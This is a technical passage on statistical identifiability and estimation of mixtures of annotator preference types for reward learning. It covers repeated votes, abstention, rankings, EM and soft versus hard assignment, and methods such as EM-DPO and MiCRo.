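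The only requirements are that the types have positive shares and differ on all three pairs. Two opposite types of equal size meet them easily, even though their single votes cancel completely. If the types agree on one of the pairs, two of the covariances are zero and the ratios are undefined. If they nearly agree on one, small errors in the covariances cause large errors in the estimated shares.

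Allman, Matias and Rhodes proved a general version, which Zhao and colleagues quote in their work on rankings. Suppose that each person gives three answers, or groups of answers, that are independent given the person's type and have $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ possible values. A mixture of $K$ types is generically identifiable if

$$\min(K,n_1)+\min(K,n_2)+\min(K,n_3) \ge 2K+2.$$

Three binary votes give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is enough for two types. For more types, one can treat a group of votes as a single answer. Five votes in groups of two, two and one give answers with 4, 4 and 2 possible values, and 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 is enough for four types. Seven votes in groups of three, three and one are enough for eight types. Repeating a single pair would take seven votes for four types and fifteen for eight, so asking about different pairs uses an annotator's time better.

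The general theorem covers almost all choice probabilities, assuming they can vary freely. If the pairs are A against B, B against C, and A against C, the theorem may not apply, because the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward difference between A and C the sum of the other two. The explicit solution for two types still works as long as the types' choice probabilities differ on all three pairs.

**Sparse data** create a different problem. The covariances describe particular pairs, so many annotators must judge the same ones. When everyone sees different prompts, each combination of pairs occurs only once, and the reward function has to connect them. With linear rewards, the expansion of the logistic function shows how. Let $P(d_1,d_2)$ be the probability that a person chooses A in two pairs with feature differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, and let $h$ again be the logistic function minus one half.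 Then

$$P(d_1,d_2) - \tfrac12 P(d_1) - \tfrac12 P(d_2) + \tfrac14 = E\big[h(\beta^\top d_1)\,h(\beta^\top d_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{16}E\big[(\beta^\top d_1)(\beta^\top d_2)\big] + \dots$$

Products of two odd powers are even, so these terms supply exactly the averages that single votes leave out. If feature differences vary continuously around zero, two votes per person determine every average of powers and products of the weights, and therefore any finite mixture, including those with opposite or indifferent types. Assuming the curve and a linear reward removes the need for a third vote and for people to judge the same pairs.

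That relies heavily on a curve that only approximates human behaviour. A safer design gives every annotator a small common set of pairs and lets the rest vary. The common set makes it possible to check how the types disagree without a reward function. It should contain pairs on which the types are likely to differ strongly. For two opposite types of equal size, a reward difference of 0.5 produces a covariance of 0.015 between two votes, and a difference of 2 produces 0.145. Detecting the smaller covariance at two standard errors takes more than a thousand annotators, while detecting the larger takes about a dozen.

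All these results also assume that the pairs a person sees do not depend on the person's type. This assumption is doubtful when annotators write their own prompts, because people with different interests will ask about different things.

### A button for "no preference"

Letting people abstain gives them nothing extra to read. If people without a preference abstain, the fraction who abstain is the probability of having no preference, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* calls $\alpha$. The average preference $\mu$ is then the votes for A minus the votes for B, each as a fraction of all responses, including abstentions. In the earlier example, nobody would abstain in the population with a 30 per cent dissenting minority, but 60 per cent would abstain in the rival population, which has the same vote shares when abstaining is not an option.

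But abstention leaves lasting disagreement undetermined, so repeats and abstention complement each other. With $\mu = 0.4$ and 10 per cent abstaining, $\tau$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.74. The 90 per cent who answer may all lean weakly the same way, or they may be a mix of firm supporters and firm opponents.

A simulation in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* illustrates this with three kinds of question that had matching vote shares. Disagreement was mostly noise in the first kind and mostly lasting in the second, and in the third many people had no preference. With 512 single votes per question, a decision rule hardly beat chance at telling the kinds apart. Repeats identified the lasting disagreement and abstentions identified the missing preferences, but separating all three kinds required both. The data came from the paper's own model, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't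 show how people would use an abstain button. Some will press it to save effort, and others because the answers are tied, hard to compare or both unacceptable. A single button doesn't distinguish these reasons.

### One choice out of three

Showing a third answer breaks the symmetry that makes opposite tastes cancel. Suppose everybody finds B and C equally good, while A is 2 points better for half the annotators and 2 points worse for the other half. When annotators choose between A and B, A gets 50 per cent of the votes, just as it would if nobody had a preference. When they choose among all three, A gets 78.7 per cent of its supporters' votes and 6.3 per cent of its opponents', for an average of 42.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent if nobody had a preference. The average rises because A's share can be up to 67 percentage points above one third among supporters, but at most 33 below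 it among opponents.

In symbols, if A has a reward advantage of $u$ over two equal rivals, the probability of choosing it is

$$\frac{e^u}{e^u+2} = \sigma(u-\ln 2) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{2}{9}u + \tfrac{1}{27}u^2 + \dots$$

The curve is a logistic function shifted away from its centre, so its expansion includes even powers, but their coefficients are small. With a reward difference of 0.5 instead of 2, A's share would be 34.2 per cent, less than one percentage point above its share from indifferent annotators.

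Fox and colleagues proved that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights under certain conditions. Rewards must be linear in features that vary continuously around zero, and the noise must have the form that gives the logit model. The options a person sees must not depend on that person's weights. The averages of high powers of the weights must not grow too fast, which is always true with finitely many types. Unlike the designs above, this approach needs only one response per person and no record of who gave it.

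Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea in their personality experiment by fitting their mixture once to choices between two phrases and once to choices among three.

| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |

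Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but only modestly. Accuracy remained about 18 and 19 points below that of models trained with the true labels, and the third personality did slightly worse than before. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of identifiability. A choice among three phrases shows that one was preferred to two others, so it would carry more information than a binary vote even in a population that binary votes can identify. A cleaner test would match the amount of information and repeat the comparison with personalities that are not opposites. A similar gain with those personalities would point to the extra information as the cause.

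The theorem requires continuous features. Suppose instead that each item has a free score, and that all annotators give Y and Z a Plackett–Luce weight of 1. In one population, 74 per cent of annotators (14 in 19) give a third item, X, a weight of 2 and 26 per cent give it 0.5. In another, 74 per cent give X a weight of 1 and 26 per cent give it 4. Both populations choose X from the three items 42.1 per cent of the time. Their choice probabilities are also the same for every pair, even though about a quarter of the first population likes X less than Y and Z, and nobody in the second does.

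### Rankings

Even a complete ranking of the three items would not distinguish these two populations. Both put X second in 31.6 per cent of rankings and last in 26.3 per cent, and since Y and Z are tied, only the position of X could differ between them. Zhao and colleagues extended this construction to any number of types, proving that a mixture of $K$ Plackett–Luce types is not strictly identifiable from rankings of $2K-1$ items or fewer.

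The proof ties all items but one, so a type's ranking probabilities depend only on the probabilities of the $2K-1$ positions the remaining item can take. Any $2K$ lists of $2K-1$ numbers are linearly dependent. Zhao and colleagues found a dependence with $K$ positive and $K$ negative coefficients. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures of $K$ types with the same ranking probabilities.

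The limit is exact for two types, because rankings of four or more items identify every mixture of two distinct types. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues showed that the ranking distributions of any four different types are linearly independent. Two rival mixtures contain at most four types between them, so they could produce the same ranking distribution only if those types' distributions were linearly dependent. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that $2K$ items are also always enough for more than two types.

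An identifiable mixture can still be hard to estimate. If the example has a fourth item, tied with Y and Z, the first population puts X second in 26.6 per cent of rankings and the second population does so in 25.9 per cent. The gap is no larger for any other position of X. Detecting this difference reliably takes well over ten thousand rankings.

Generic identifiability allows many more types, up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ when the number of items $m$ is at least six. The proof uses the three-answer theorem of Allman and colleagues. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person's rankings of separate sets of items are independent given the person's type, so one can split the items into two large sets and one pair and treat the ranking within each as a separate answer. With six items, these sets are three pairs, so one ranking contains the three linked votes that identify two types.

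| Items ranked | Exceptions certainly exist for | Proof of identifiability covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 3 or more types | 2 types, without exceptions |
| 6 | 4 or more types | 2 types, without exceptions |
| 8 | 5 or more types | up to 6 types, generically |
| 10 | 6 or more types | up to 24 types, generically |

These proofs do not cover the Irish election study, which has four types but only five candidates. Strict identifiability for four types would require at least eight. Still, the theorems do not show that the published voting blocs are ambiguous. Complete rankings of five candidates have 119 free frequencies, against 19 unknowns for four types, and in the known counterexamples four candidates are equally popular within every bloc. But there is no guarantee that the blocs are unique, and Irish voters may rank as few candidates as they like, so their ballots provide less information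 than complete rankings would.

### Partial rankings

Ranking a long list is tiring, and annotators may prefer to name a few favourites. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, worked out which shorter formats are enough. They considered people who rank their top $l_1$ items out of all of them and people who rank a given set of $l_2$ items. If the data contain only these formats and smaller ones, and $l_1 + l_2 \le 2K-1$, then the mixture is not strictly identifiable. (Without any rankings of given sets, $l_2$ counts as 1.) For two types, the two sizes must therefore add up to at least four. With four or more items in total, Zhao and Xia proved that any one of these designs is sufficient:

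- rankings of everyone's top three items
- rankings of the top two items, together with votes on all pairs
- choices of one favourite from sets of two, three and four items
- rankings of sets of four items

The second design is attractive for reward learning, where pairwise votes are already plentiful. Top-two rankings alone would not be enough to separate the types, but the pairwise votes can come from different people than the rankings do. A developer could therefore add a modest number of top-two rankings to an existing anonymous dataset.

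Choices from sets of different sizes work because they can replace rankings. B is the favourite among B, C and D if it is the best of all four items, or if A is the best and B comes second. Subtracting two choice frequencies therefore gives the frequency of a ranking:

$$P(A \text{ first}, B \text{ second}) = P(B \text{ from } \{B,C,D\}) - P(B \text{ from } \{A,B,C,D\}).$$

Different people can answer the two questions, since the equation holds for averages over the population. To save effort with many items, Zhao and Xia divide them into groups of four that share one item. This fails if the two types are equally common, because the answers for each group then give two sets of scores without showing which sets from different groups belong to the same type. Adding some questions that mix items from several groups would solve this problem.

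Their model also draws the format at random, independently of the annotator's type. This independence may not hold if people choose their own format. For instance, if impatient annotators prefer short answers and also rank fewer items, the format is evidence about the type, and a model that omits this link will misestimate the share of each type.

### Rankings with features

The results for rankings treat each item's score as a free parameter, while reward models usually compute scores from features. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) extends the results to linear rewards. For a single type, the weights are identifiable if and only if no combination of features is constant within every annotator's list. For example, if the number of citations in an answer is always proportional to its length, we cannot tell from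 rankings whether people value length or citations.

The paper gives an example with two cars, described by price and fuel economy, and two customers with different incomes. Two sets of weights predict the same choices, but under one, richer customers favour cheaper cars, and under the other, they favour more expensive ones. Both sets would predict further choices between these cars equally well, so the ambiguity matters only if someone wants to interpret the weights or apply them to other cars.

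For mixtures, the theorem combines this condition on features with the result for free scores. Two types are identifiable from rankings of four or more items if the features vary enough and some of the rankings are complete. The free-score result for two types has no exceptions, so it also covers the restricted scores that a linear reward can produce. For three or more types, the free-score result is only generic, and the restricted scores might all be exceptions to it.

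Even with two types, the features can satisfy the theorem's condition across the whole dataset without separating the types. Suppose half the annotators like long, formal answers and half like short, informal ones, and each person ranks one set of answers that differ only in length or only in formality. The rankings would be the same if half liked long, informal answers and half liked short, formal ones. Because the shares are equal, the data don't show which taste in length goes with which taste in formality. Answers that differ in both respects would show this, as would two rankings by the same person, one for length and one for formality.

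### How many items to rank

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* tests rankings in robotics and uses the generic bound to choose the number of trajectories in each question, which gives six for two types. Four would be enough under the stronger theorem for two types, but six yield more information per question.

The experiments used a simulated lunar lander and videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. In simulations with two types, the error of a two-type model fell over 15 rankings, while a single reward function hardly improved. The paper's method for choosing questions picks the set of trajectories whose ranking should reveal most about the shares and weights, given the answers so far. To reach the same predictive performance as random questions, it needed about 35 per cent fewer rankings in the lander simulation and about 25 per cent fewer in the robot simulation.

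Two studies with people gave similar results. In the first, 24 people ranked lander trajectories, and each question came with an instruction to aim for either a soft landing or a long flight. The experimenters drew the instructions at random, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, and hid them from the learning algorithm. Nine or ten rankings of chosen questions worked as well as 15 rankings of random ones. In the second, 13 pairs of people ranked robot videos by their own preferences, and choosing the questions reduced the number of rankings needed by about 10 per cent. Only the second study involved real differences in taste, since the instructions created the types in the first.

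All the experiments used six items per question, so they don show how many are necessary. In one simulation with five types, the method still clearly outperformed the alternatives, although the bound covers only two types with six items. This is consistent with the theory because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The simulated rewards also depended on just three features, which leaves far fewer unknowns than a separate, unconstrained score for each trajectory.

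### What each design identifies

| Feedback | What it identifies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One binary vote per person | Average preference on each pair; types in favourable cases | For linear types: logistic curve, continuous features, no opposite or indifferent types |
| The same, with an option to abstain | Also the fraction without a preference | People abstain when, and only when, they have no preference |
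| Two votes per person on one pair | Lasting disagreement on that pair | Fresh judgement each time |
| $2K-1$ votes per person on one pair | Shares and choice probabilities of $K$ types on that pair | Fresh judgement; all types differ on the pair |
| Three votes per person on three pairs | Shares and choice probabilities of two types | Many people judge the same pairs; the types differ on all three |
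| Two votes per person on varying pairs | Any finite mixture of linear rewards | Logistic curve; features vary continuously around zero |
| One choice out of three per person | Any finite mixture of linear rewards | Logit noise; features vary continuously around zero |
| Rankings of three items | Not every mixture of two types | Free scores |
| Rankings of four items, or of the top two plus votes on all pairs | Every mixture of two types | Plackett–Luce model; format independent of type |
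| Rankings of $m \ge 6$ items | Almost every mixture of up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ types | Plackett–Luce model; free scores |

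## Fitting the mixture by direct maximisation and by EM

Even when the data identify the types, a fitting method still has to find them. The usual choice is maximum likelihood, which looks for the rewards and shares that make the observed votes most probable. For data with identities, the quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the likelihood given earlier:

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k F_k(i), \qquad F_k(i) = \prod_j p_k(i,j),$$

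where $F_k(i)$ is the probability of all of annotator $i$'s votes under type $k$. The logarithm of a sum does not split into one term per type, so one cannot simply fit the types one at a time. Direct maximisation climbs $\ell$ by gradient steps on all the parameters together. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the rewards and shares. The two are more closely related than they look.

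### The gradient

Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters of type $k$'s reward function. Since $\nabla F = F\,\nabla \log F$, differentiating $\ell$ gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_k} \ell = \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p_k(i,j), \qquad \gamma_{ik} = \frac{\alpha_k F_k(i)}{\sum_l \alpha_l F_l(i)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$, given that annotator's votes and the current parameters. Statisticians call it the *responsibility*. The gradient for type $k$ is therefore the same as for a single reward model, except that annotator $i$'s contribution is weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.

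In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote for $w$ over $l$ contributes

$$\gamma_{ik}\,\big(1-p_k(i,j)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\big[r_k(x,w)-r_k(x,l)\big].$$

A vote changes a type's rewards most when the annotator probably belongs to that type but the type's current rewards make the vote unlikely.

The shares must stay positive and add up to one. Writing $\alpha_k = e^{a_k}/\sum_l e^{a_l}$ ensures this, and the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $a_k$ is then $\sum_i (\gamma_{ik} - \alpha_k)$. At a maximum this derivative is zero, so each share equals the average responsibility for its type.

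### The two steps of EM

EM replaces $\ell$ with a lower bound that is easier to maximise. Choose any positive weights $q_{ik}$ that add up to one for each annotator. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \sum_k q_{ik}\,\frac{\alpha_k F_k(i)}{q_{ik}} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\alpha_k F_k(i)}{q_{ik}}.$$

The left side is annotator $i$'s term in $\ell$. The two sides are equal when $q_{ik} = \gamma_{ik}$, because the fraction inside the logarithm is then the same for every type.

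The E-step computes the responsibilities from the current parameters and uses them as the weights. The M-step holds the weights fixed and maximises the right side, where the types now have separate terms:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{ik}, \qquad \theta_k^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\theta_k} \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_k(i,j).$$

Each component's new share is its average responsibility across annotators. Its new reward function comes from an ordinary preference fit, with each annotator weighted by the component's responsibility for them. With linear rewards, this fit is a weighted logistic regression.

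An EM iteration never lowers the likelihood. After the E-step, the lower bound on $\ell$ equals $\ell$ at the old parameters. The M-step cannot lower the bound, and $\ell$ at the new parameters is at least as high as the bound there. However, EM can still settle at a local optimum or a saddle point instead of the global maximum, depending on where it starts.

At the old parameters, the bound and $\ell$ have the same value and the same gradient. If the M-step is a single gradient step and the responsibilities are recomputed after it, EM is therefore gradient ascent on $\ell$. The two methods differ only in how long they use the old responsibilities before recomputing them.

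### Four annotators by hand

Suppose four annotators each vote three times on a single pair. Two always choose A and the other two never do. The fit starts with two types of equal size, which choose A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

For an annotator with three votes for A, type 1 gives a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216 and type 2 gives 0.4³ = 0.064. The responsibilities are therefore 0.216/0.280 = 0.771 for type 1 and 0.229 for type 2. They are reversed for the other two annotators. Type 1 then has a total weight of 0.771 + 0.771 + 0.229 + 0.229 = 2, so its share stays at one half. Its new probability of voting for A is its weighted fraction of votes for A, (0.771 + 0.771)/2 = 0.771, and type 2's is 0.229. The next responsibilities are about 0.975 and 0.025.

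| Refits so far | Type 1's probability of choosing A | Type 1's reward difference | Responsibility of type 1 for those who always chose A | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.41 | 0.771 | −7.86 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 1.22 | 0.975 | −5.78 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 3.65 | 0.99998 | −3.08 |
| 3 | 0.99998 | 10.95 | 1.00000 | −2.77 |

The reward difference triples at each EM iteration because three identical votes give an annotator three times the log odds of belonging to type 1 that one vote would. With one vote per annotator, the reward difference would not change. The responsibilities would be 0.6 and 0.4, and so would the refitted probabilities. EM would stop at once from any mirrored pair of probabilities between 0 and 1, and every such pair would have the same likelihood. In practice, non-identifiability therefore appears as a fit that converges to its own starting values.

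With three votes, the probabilities approach 1 and 0 and the log-likelihood approaches −2.77, but no finite rewards reach that limit, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Direct maximisation has the same problem, because the likelihood itself has no maximum. This can happen whenever the votes attributed to a type all agree, which becomes more likely as types get smaller and annotators cast fewer votes.

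**Regularisation** makes the estimate finite. Subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta_k^2$ from the log-likelihood for each type's reward difference $\Delta_k$ is equivalent to placing a normal prior on $\Delta_k$. The M-step then maximises the bound minus the penalty, and by the proof above the penalised likelihood never falls. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, while $\lambda = 0.25$ gives 0.90 and 0.10. If $\lambda$ exceeds 3, both probabilities return to 0.5 and the types can no longer be told apart. The votes show that the two pairs of annotators differ, but the size of the estimated difference depends largely on the penalty. Anyone who reports the strength of a type's preferences should therefore refit the model with different penalties.

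### What changes with a neural network

With a large network, practitioners take a few gradient steps in the M-step instead of maximising exactly. The proof that EM never lowers the likelihood still holds, because it only requires the new parameters to raise the bound. Statisticians call this generalised EM.

Each refit is no longer guaranteed to raise the bound. Training on small random batches follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a step that improves the fit to one batch can worsen it on the rest. Momentum or too high a learning rate can also make a step worsen the fit. The log-likelihood may then fall between rounds even if the code is correct, whereas with an exact M-step a fall would prove that the code has a bug. One can still compute $\ell$ on the whole training set after each round and keep the best parameters found.

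With longer training, a flexible network can memorise the votes of the annotators who currently have high responsibility for its type. It then predicts those votes almost perfectly, which pushes the annotators' responsibilities closer to one and makes an accidental early grouping permanent. Computing the responsibilities from votes that the last refit did not use would reveal this, but would leave less data for training.

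### Soft and hard assignment

EM uses *soft assignment*, dividing each annotator between the types in proportion to the responsibilities. *Hard assignment* places each annotator wholly in the most probable type and refits each type on its own members. It is simpler and avoids training every reward function on every annotator's votes, but it biases the result by ignoring uncertainty about which type each annotator belongs to.

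Suppose half the annotators choose A with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3, and each votes three times. Hard assignment puts everyone with two or three votes for A in type 1. This group chose A 79 per cent of the time, so the refit raises type 1's probability of choosing A from the true 0.7 to 0.79 and its reward difference from 0.85 to 1.32. This is a selection effect, because each type loses members whose votes happened to look like the other type's and gains outsiders whose votes looked like its own. Soft assignment started at the true values stays there if the sample is large enough.

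The bias shrinks with more votes per annotator, but not with more annotators. With nine votes per person, the fitted probability is 0.72. Hard assignment can also make an indifferent population look polarised. If everyone is indifferent and votes three times, hard assignment would split them into two equal groups that choose A with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Soft EM on the same data would slowly bring the two types back together.

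The fitted shares are also wrong. Suppose the first type in the example makes up 80 per cent of the annotators instead of half. If the assignment uses $F_k(i)$ alone, the minority's fitted share is 33 per cent instead of 20. If it uses $\alpha_k F_k(i)$ and starts from the true values, annotators with a single vote for A move to the majority. The fitted minority then shrinks to 9 per cent of annotators, none of whom ever choose A. Further rounds don't change either result.

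Two early methods for reward learning assign people outright and leave out the shares. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues start from a set of pretrained reward models, assign each annotator to the one with the highest $F_k(i)$, refit each model on its own annotators and repeat. They do not explain how the pretrained models differ from one another. They also present the procedure as maximising a mixture likelihood with shares and a separate sum for each vote, but it does not. The assignments and refits instead climb

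$$\sum_i \max_k \log F_k(i).$$

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) state this objective in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their method first learns a common representation of the answers from everyone's votes. It then holds the representation fixed and looks for $K$ reward functions that are linear in it, assigning each person to the function that fits them best. They write this step as an exact maximisation but use EM in practice.

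Neither paper's experiments test hard assignment severely. Chakraborty and colleagues used 60 simulated training users from two groups of equal size. In one dataset, one group wanted answers that an elementary school child could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could understand. After four rounds, every user was in the right cluster, as expected with such different tastes. Park and colleagues fitted two clusters to the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons each. With so many comparisons, an average advantage of only 0.01 in log-probability per comparison gives odds of $e^{54}$ to one, so soft and hard assignment would agree. A typical annotator in a crowdsourced dataset makes far fewer comparisons, and for such people the biases above are a concern.

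### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues apply soft EM to language models. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the language model itself as the reward function. An answer's implied reward is $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)]$, up to a constant for each prompt. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ is a positive number, unrelated to the weight vectors of linear rewards. If an annotator sees the set of answers $Y$ and picks $y_w$, type $k$ gives this choice the probability

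$$P_k(y_w \mid x, Y) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)}\big)}{\sum_{y \in Y}\exp\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\big)}.$$

The formula covers both votes on pairs and choices out of three. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Make $K$ copies of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, one for each type, and set every share to $1/K$.
2. For each annotator, multiply the probabilities of that person's choices under each type, multiply by the type's share, and rescale the results to add up to one. These are the responsibilities.
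3. Set each share to the average responsibility for its type.
4. Train each type's model on all the choices, with each annotator's terms in the DPO loss weighted by the responsibility.
5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then output the models and the responsibilities.

If the models share some parameters, step 4 trains them jointly.

The boxed version of the paper's algorithm leaves $\beta$ out of the choice probability, although the derivation in the appendix includes it. Anyone implementing the algorithm needs to restore it. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so omitting it makes the implied rewards ten times larger and would make the soft assignment nearly hard. Suppose an annotator casts three votes, and for each one the log-ratio difference between the chosen and rejected answers is 2 under one type and −2 under the other. If the two types have equal shares, the responsibility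 of the first type is 0.65 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.998 without $\beta$.

The starting point also matters. If the models start as identical copies with equal shares, every type has a responsibility of $1/K$ for every annotator, so all the models have the same training objective and only chance differences in training could separate them. Chidambaram and colleagues explain in their discussion of limitations that they actually started from a k-means clustering, which groups similar data points around $K$ centres.

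The EM-DPO experiments trained Mistral 7B for five rounds, with one pass over the data in each. The low learning rate and short training also act as regularisation by keeping the implied rewards from growing without limit. On simulated voters from four countries with 32 votes each, EM-DPO's accuracy was within one percentage point of a much simpler baseline's in every country. The baseline clustered people once, by the average embedding of the texts they preferred, and then trained a separate model on each cluster. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer repeated soft assignment over a single good clustering.

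### Shares that depend on the prompt

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, maximises a likelihood directly, without an E-step. Its unit is the vote, and its shares are functions $f_k(x)$ of the prompt. For $n$ votes, in which the annotator preferred $w$ to $l$, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,w)-r_k(x,l)\big) \;+\; \frac{0.5}{n}\sum \sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x).$$

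The second term penalises unequal shares to prevent one type from dominating. The reward functions are $K$ linear layers on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and a small network computes the shares.

The gradient has the same form as before, but each responsibility is now computed from a single vote. With equal shares and choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, one vote can raise a responsibility only from 0.5 to 0.7, and the responsibility for the same person's next vote starts again from 0.5.

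Since the model never uses information about which votes came from the same person, it must distinguish the types in another way. For one prompt with two answers, the data give a single vote share. If one type's choice probability is above that share and the other's is below it, suitable type shares $f_k(x)$ fit it exactly. The rewards would therefore be almost undetermined if the type shares could vary freely from prompt to prompt. They are restricted because each type uses the same linear weights for all prompts and a small network must produce all the type shares.

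Variation in the shares across prompts can even help identify the types. In the earlier example, where types with opposite weights $b$ and $-b$ have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, single votes match those of a population in which 40 per cent have weights $b$ and the rest are indifferent. On prompts where the shares are reversed, the votes match a population in which 40 per cent have weights $-b$. The first population cannot explain these votes, so they reveal the opposite type.

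Suppose that 90 per cent of votes favour the shorter answer to factual questions and the longer answer to requests for stories. There may be two groups of voters, one dominating on factual questions and the other on stories. But there may instead be only one kind of voter, who prefers short factual answers and long stories. Anonymous votes cannot distinguish these explanations if the reward function can depend on the prompt. The features of the frozen model may well allow this, since it processes the prompt and answer together. Knowing how the data were collected can distinguish them. If annotators receive their prompts at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, the mix of people is the same for every prompt. Shares that vary with the prompt then cannot be population shares and must describe something else, such as which criterion people apply to which question.

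That reading suits the criterion-based ratings in the training data of Shen and colleagues. They compared the best reward function for each dimension of quality, and report that MiCRo's were on average more accurate than those from a mixture with fixed shares, by 5.5 per cent on one dataset and 1.1 per cent on the other. They describe the fixed-share mixture as the approach of MaxMin-RLHF. It matches the objective printed in that paper, but not the algorithm, which assigns all of a person's comparisons to one component, so the result is not evidence against using people's identities.

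The penalty is averaged over the votes, like the likelihood term, so its influence does not fade as the dataset grows. Suppose two types choose A with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the first type's true share is 90 per cent at every prompt. With the rewards held at their true values, the fitted share would be about 76 per cent, however many votes there were.

In a second stage, MiCRo uses about 50 labelled examples per criterion to adjust the shares to a stated context, such as a user's instructions. It multiplies each type's current share by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability the type gives to the observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to one. It then trains the small network to predict these responsibilities, keeping the rewards fixed. When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, computing the responsibilities is exactly the E-step, and training the network is a partial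 M-step for the shares. A higher temperature makes the responsibilities less extreme. Unlike anonymous votes alone, the context indicates which criterion lies behind the choice.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Bayesian methods put a prior on the rewards and shares and draw many plausible parameter settings instead of finding a single best one. A common scheme, Gibbs sampling, resembles EM with random draws. Each round draws a type for each annotator, with the responsibilities as probabilities, then draws the shares given the number of annotators in each type and the rewards given the votes of each type's current members. An annotator with responsibilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is assigned to the first type in about 70 per cent of the rounds, so the sampled rewards reflect the uncertainty about membership.

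In the four-annotator example, if the two people who always chose A form a type, and that type's probability of choosing A has a uniform prior, their six votes give a 95 per cent interval from 0.59 to 0.996. This interval shows the uncertainty that the maximum likelihood estimate of 1 leaves out. The numbering of the types may switch between posterior draws, so the types need relabelling before the draws are averaged.

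| Method | Unit assigned | Assignment | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Person | Hard, ignoring shares | Pretrained reward models |
| Clustering (Park and colleagues) | Person | Hard, ignoring shares | Representation learned from everyone; clusters defined by an exact maximum |
| EM-DPO (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Person | Soft | Identical copies in the printed algorithm; k-means in practice |
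| MiCRo (Shen and colleagues) | Vote | Soft, with shares that depend on the prompt | Linear layers on a frozen reward model |
| Gibbs sampling | Person | Random draw from the responsibilities | User's choice, preferably several |

### Choosing an estimator

For linear rewards and a few thousand annotators, computing time hardly matters. EM is easy to program, needs no learning rate and has a built-in check, since the likelihood must not fall. But it can be slow when the types overlap. For example, with two mirrored types of equal size and three votes per person, if the types choose A with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each round near the maximum removes about 43 per cent of the remaining error, and five rounds leave 6 per cent. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each round removes only 14 per cent, and five rounds leave 46 per cent. A small change between rounds is therefore poor evidence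 of convergence. Direct maximisation with a method that also uses the curvature of the likelihood is usually faster near the end, so it makes sense to begin with EM and then switch to such a method.

Direct maximisation is better for obtaining standard errors, because they come from the curvature of $\ell$. Ordinary regression software also reports standard errors when used for the M-step, but it treats the responsibilities as known. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example with 200 annotators, the standard error of the reward difference is 0.14, whereas the software would report 0.09 from the M-step. The bootstrap, which refits the mixture to many random resamples of the data, works with either method. It must resample whole annotators, not single votes, to preserve the links between a person's votes. None of these standard errors reflects the possibility that the search found the wrong optimum.

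EM has a practical advantage with large models because it fits existing training code. The responsibility for an annotator depends on all of that person's votes, which may be scattered over many training batches. EM computes the responsibilities once per round and stores them, so each vote becomes an ordinary training example with a weight. Direct maximisation has to keep each annotator's votes together in a batch. If it computes responsibilities from only the votes in each batch, and each batch holds one vote per person, it maximises a likelihood that ignores annotator identities. This discards the information that separates opposite types, and does so without producing an error message.

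Long records also cause numerical underflow. Even if a model gives every vote a probability of 0.8, the product over 5,373 votes is about $10^{-521}$, which rounds to zero in double precision. The responsibilities then become zero divided by zero. Adding log-probabilities instead, and subtracting the largest total before exponentiating, avoids this.

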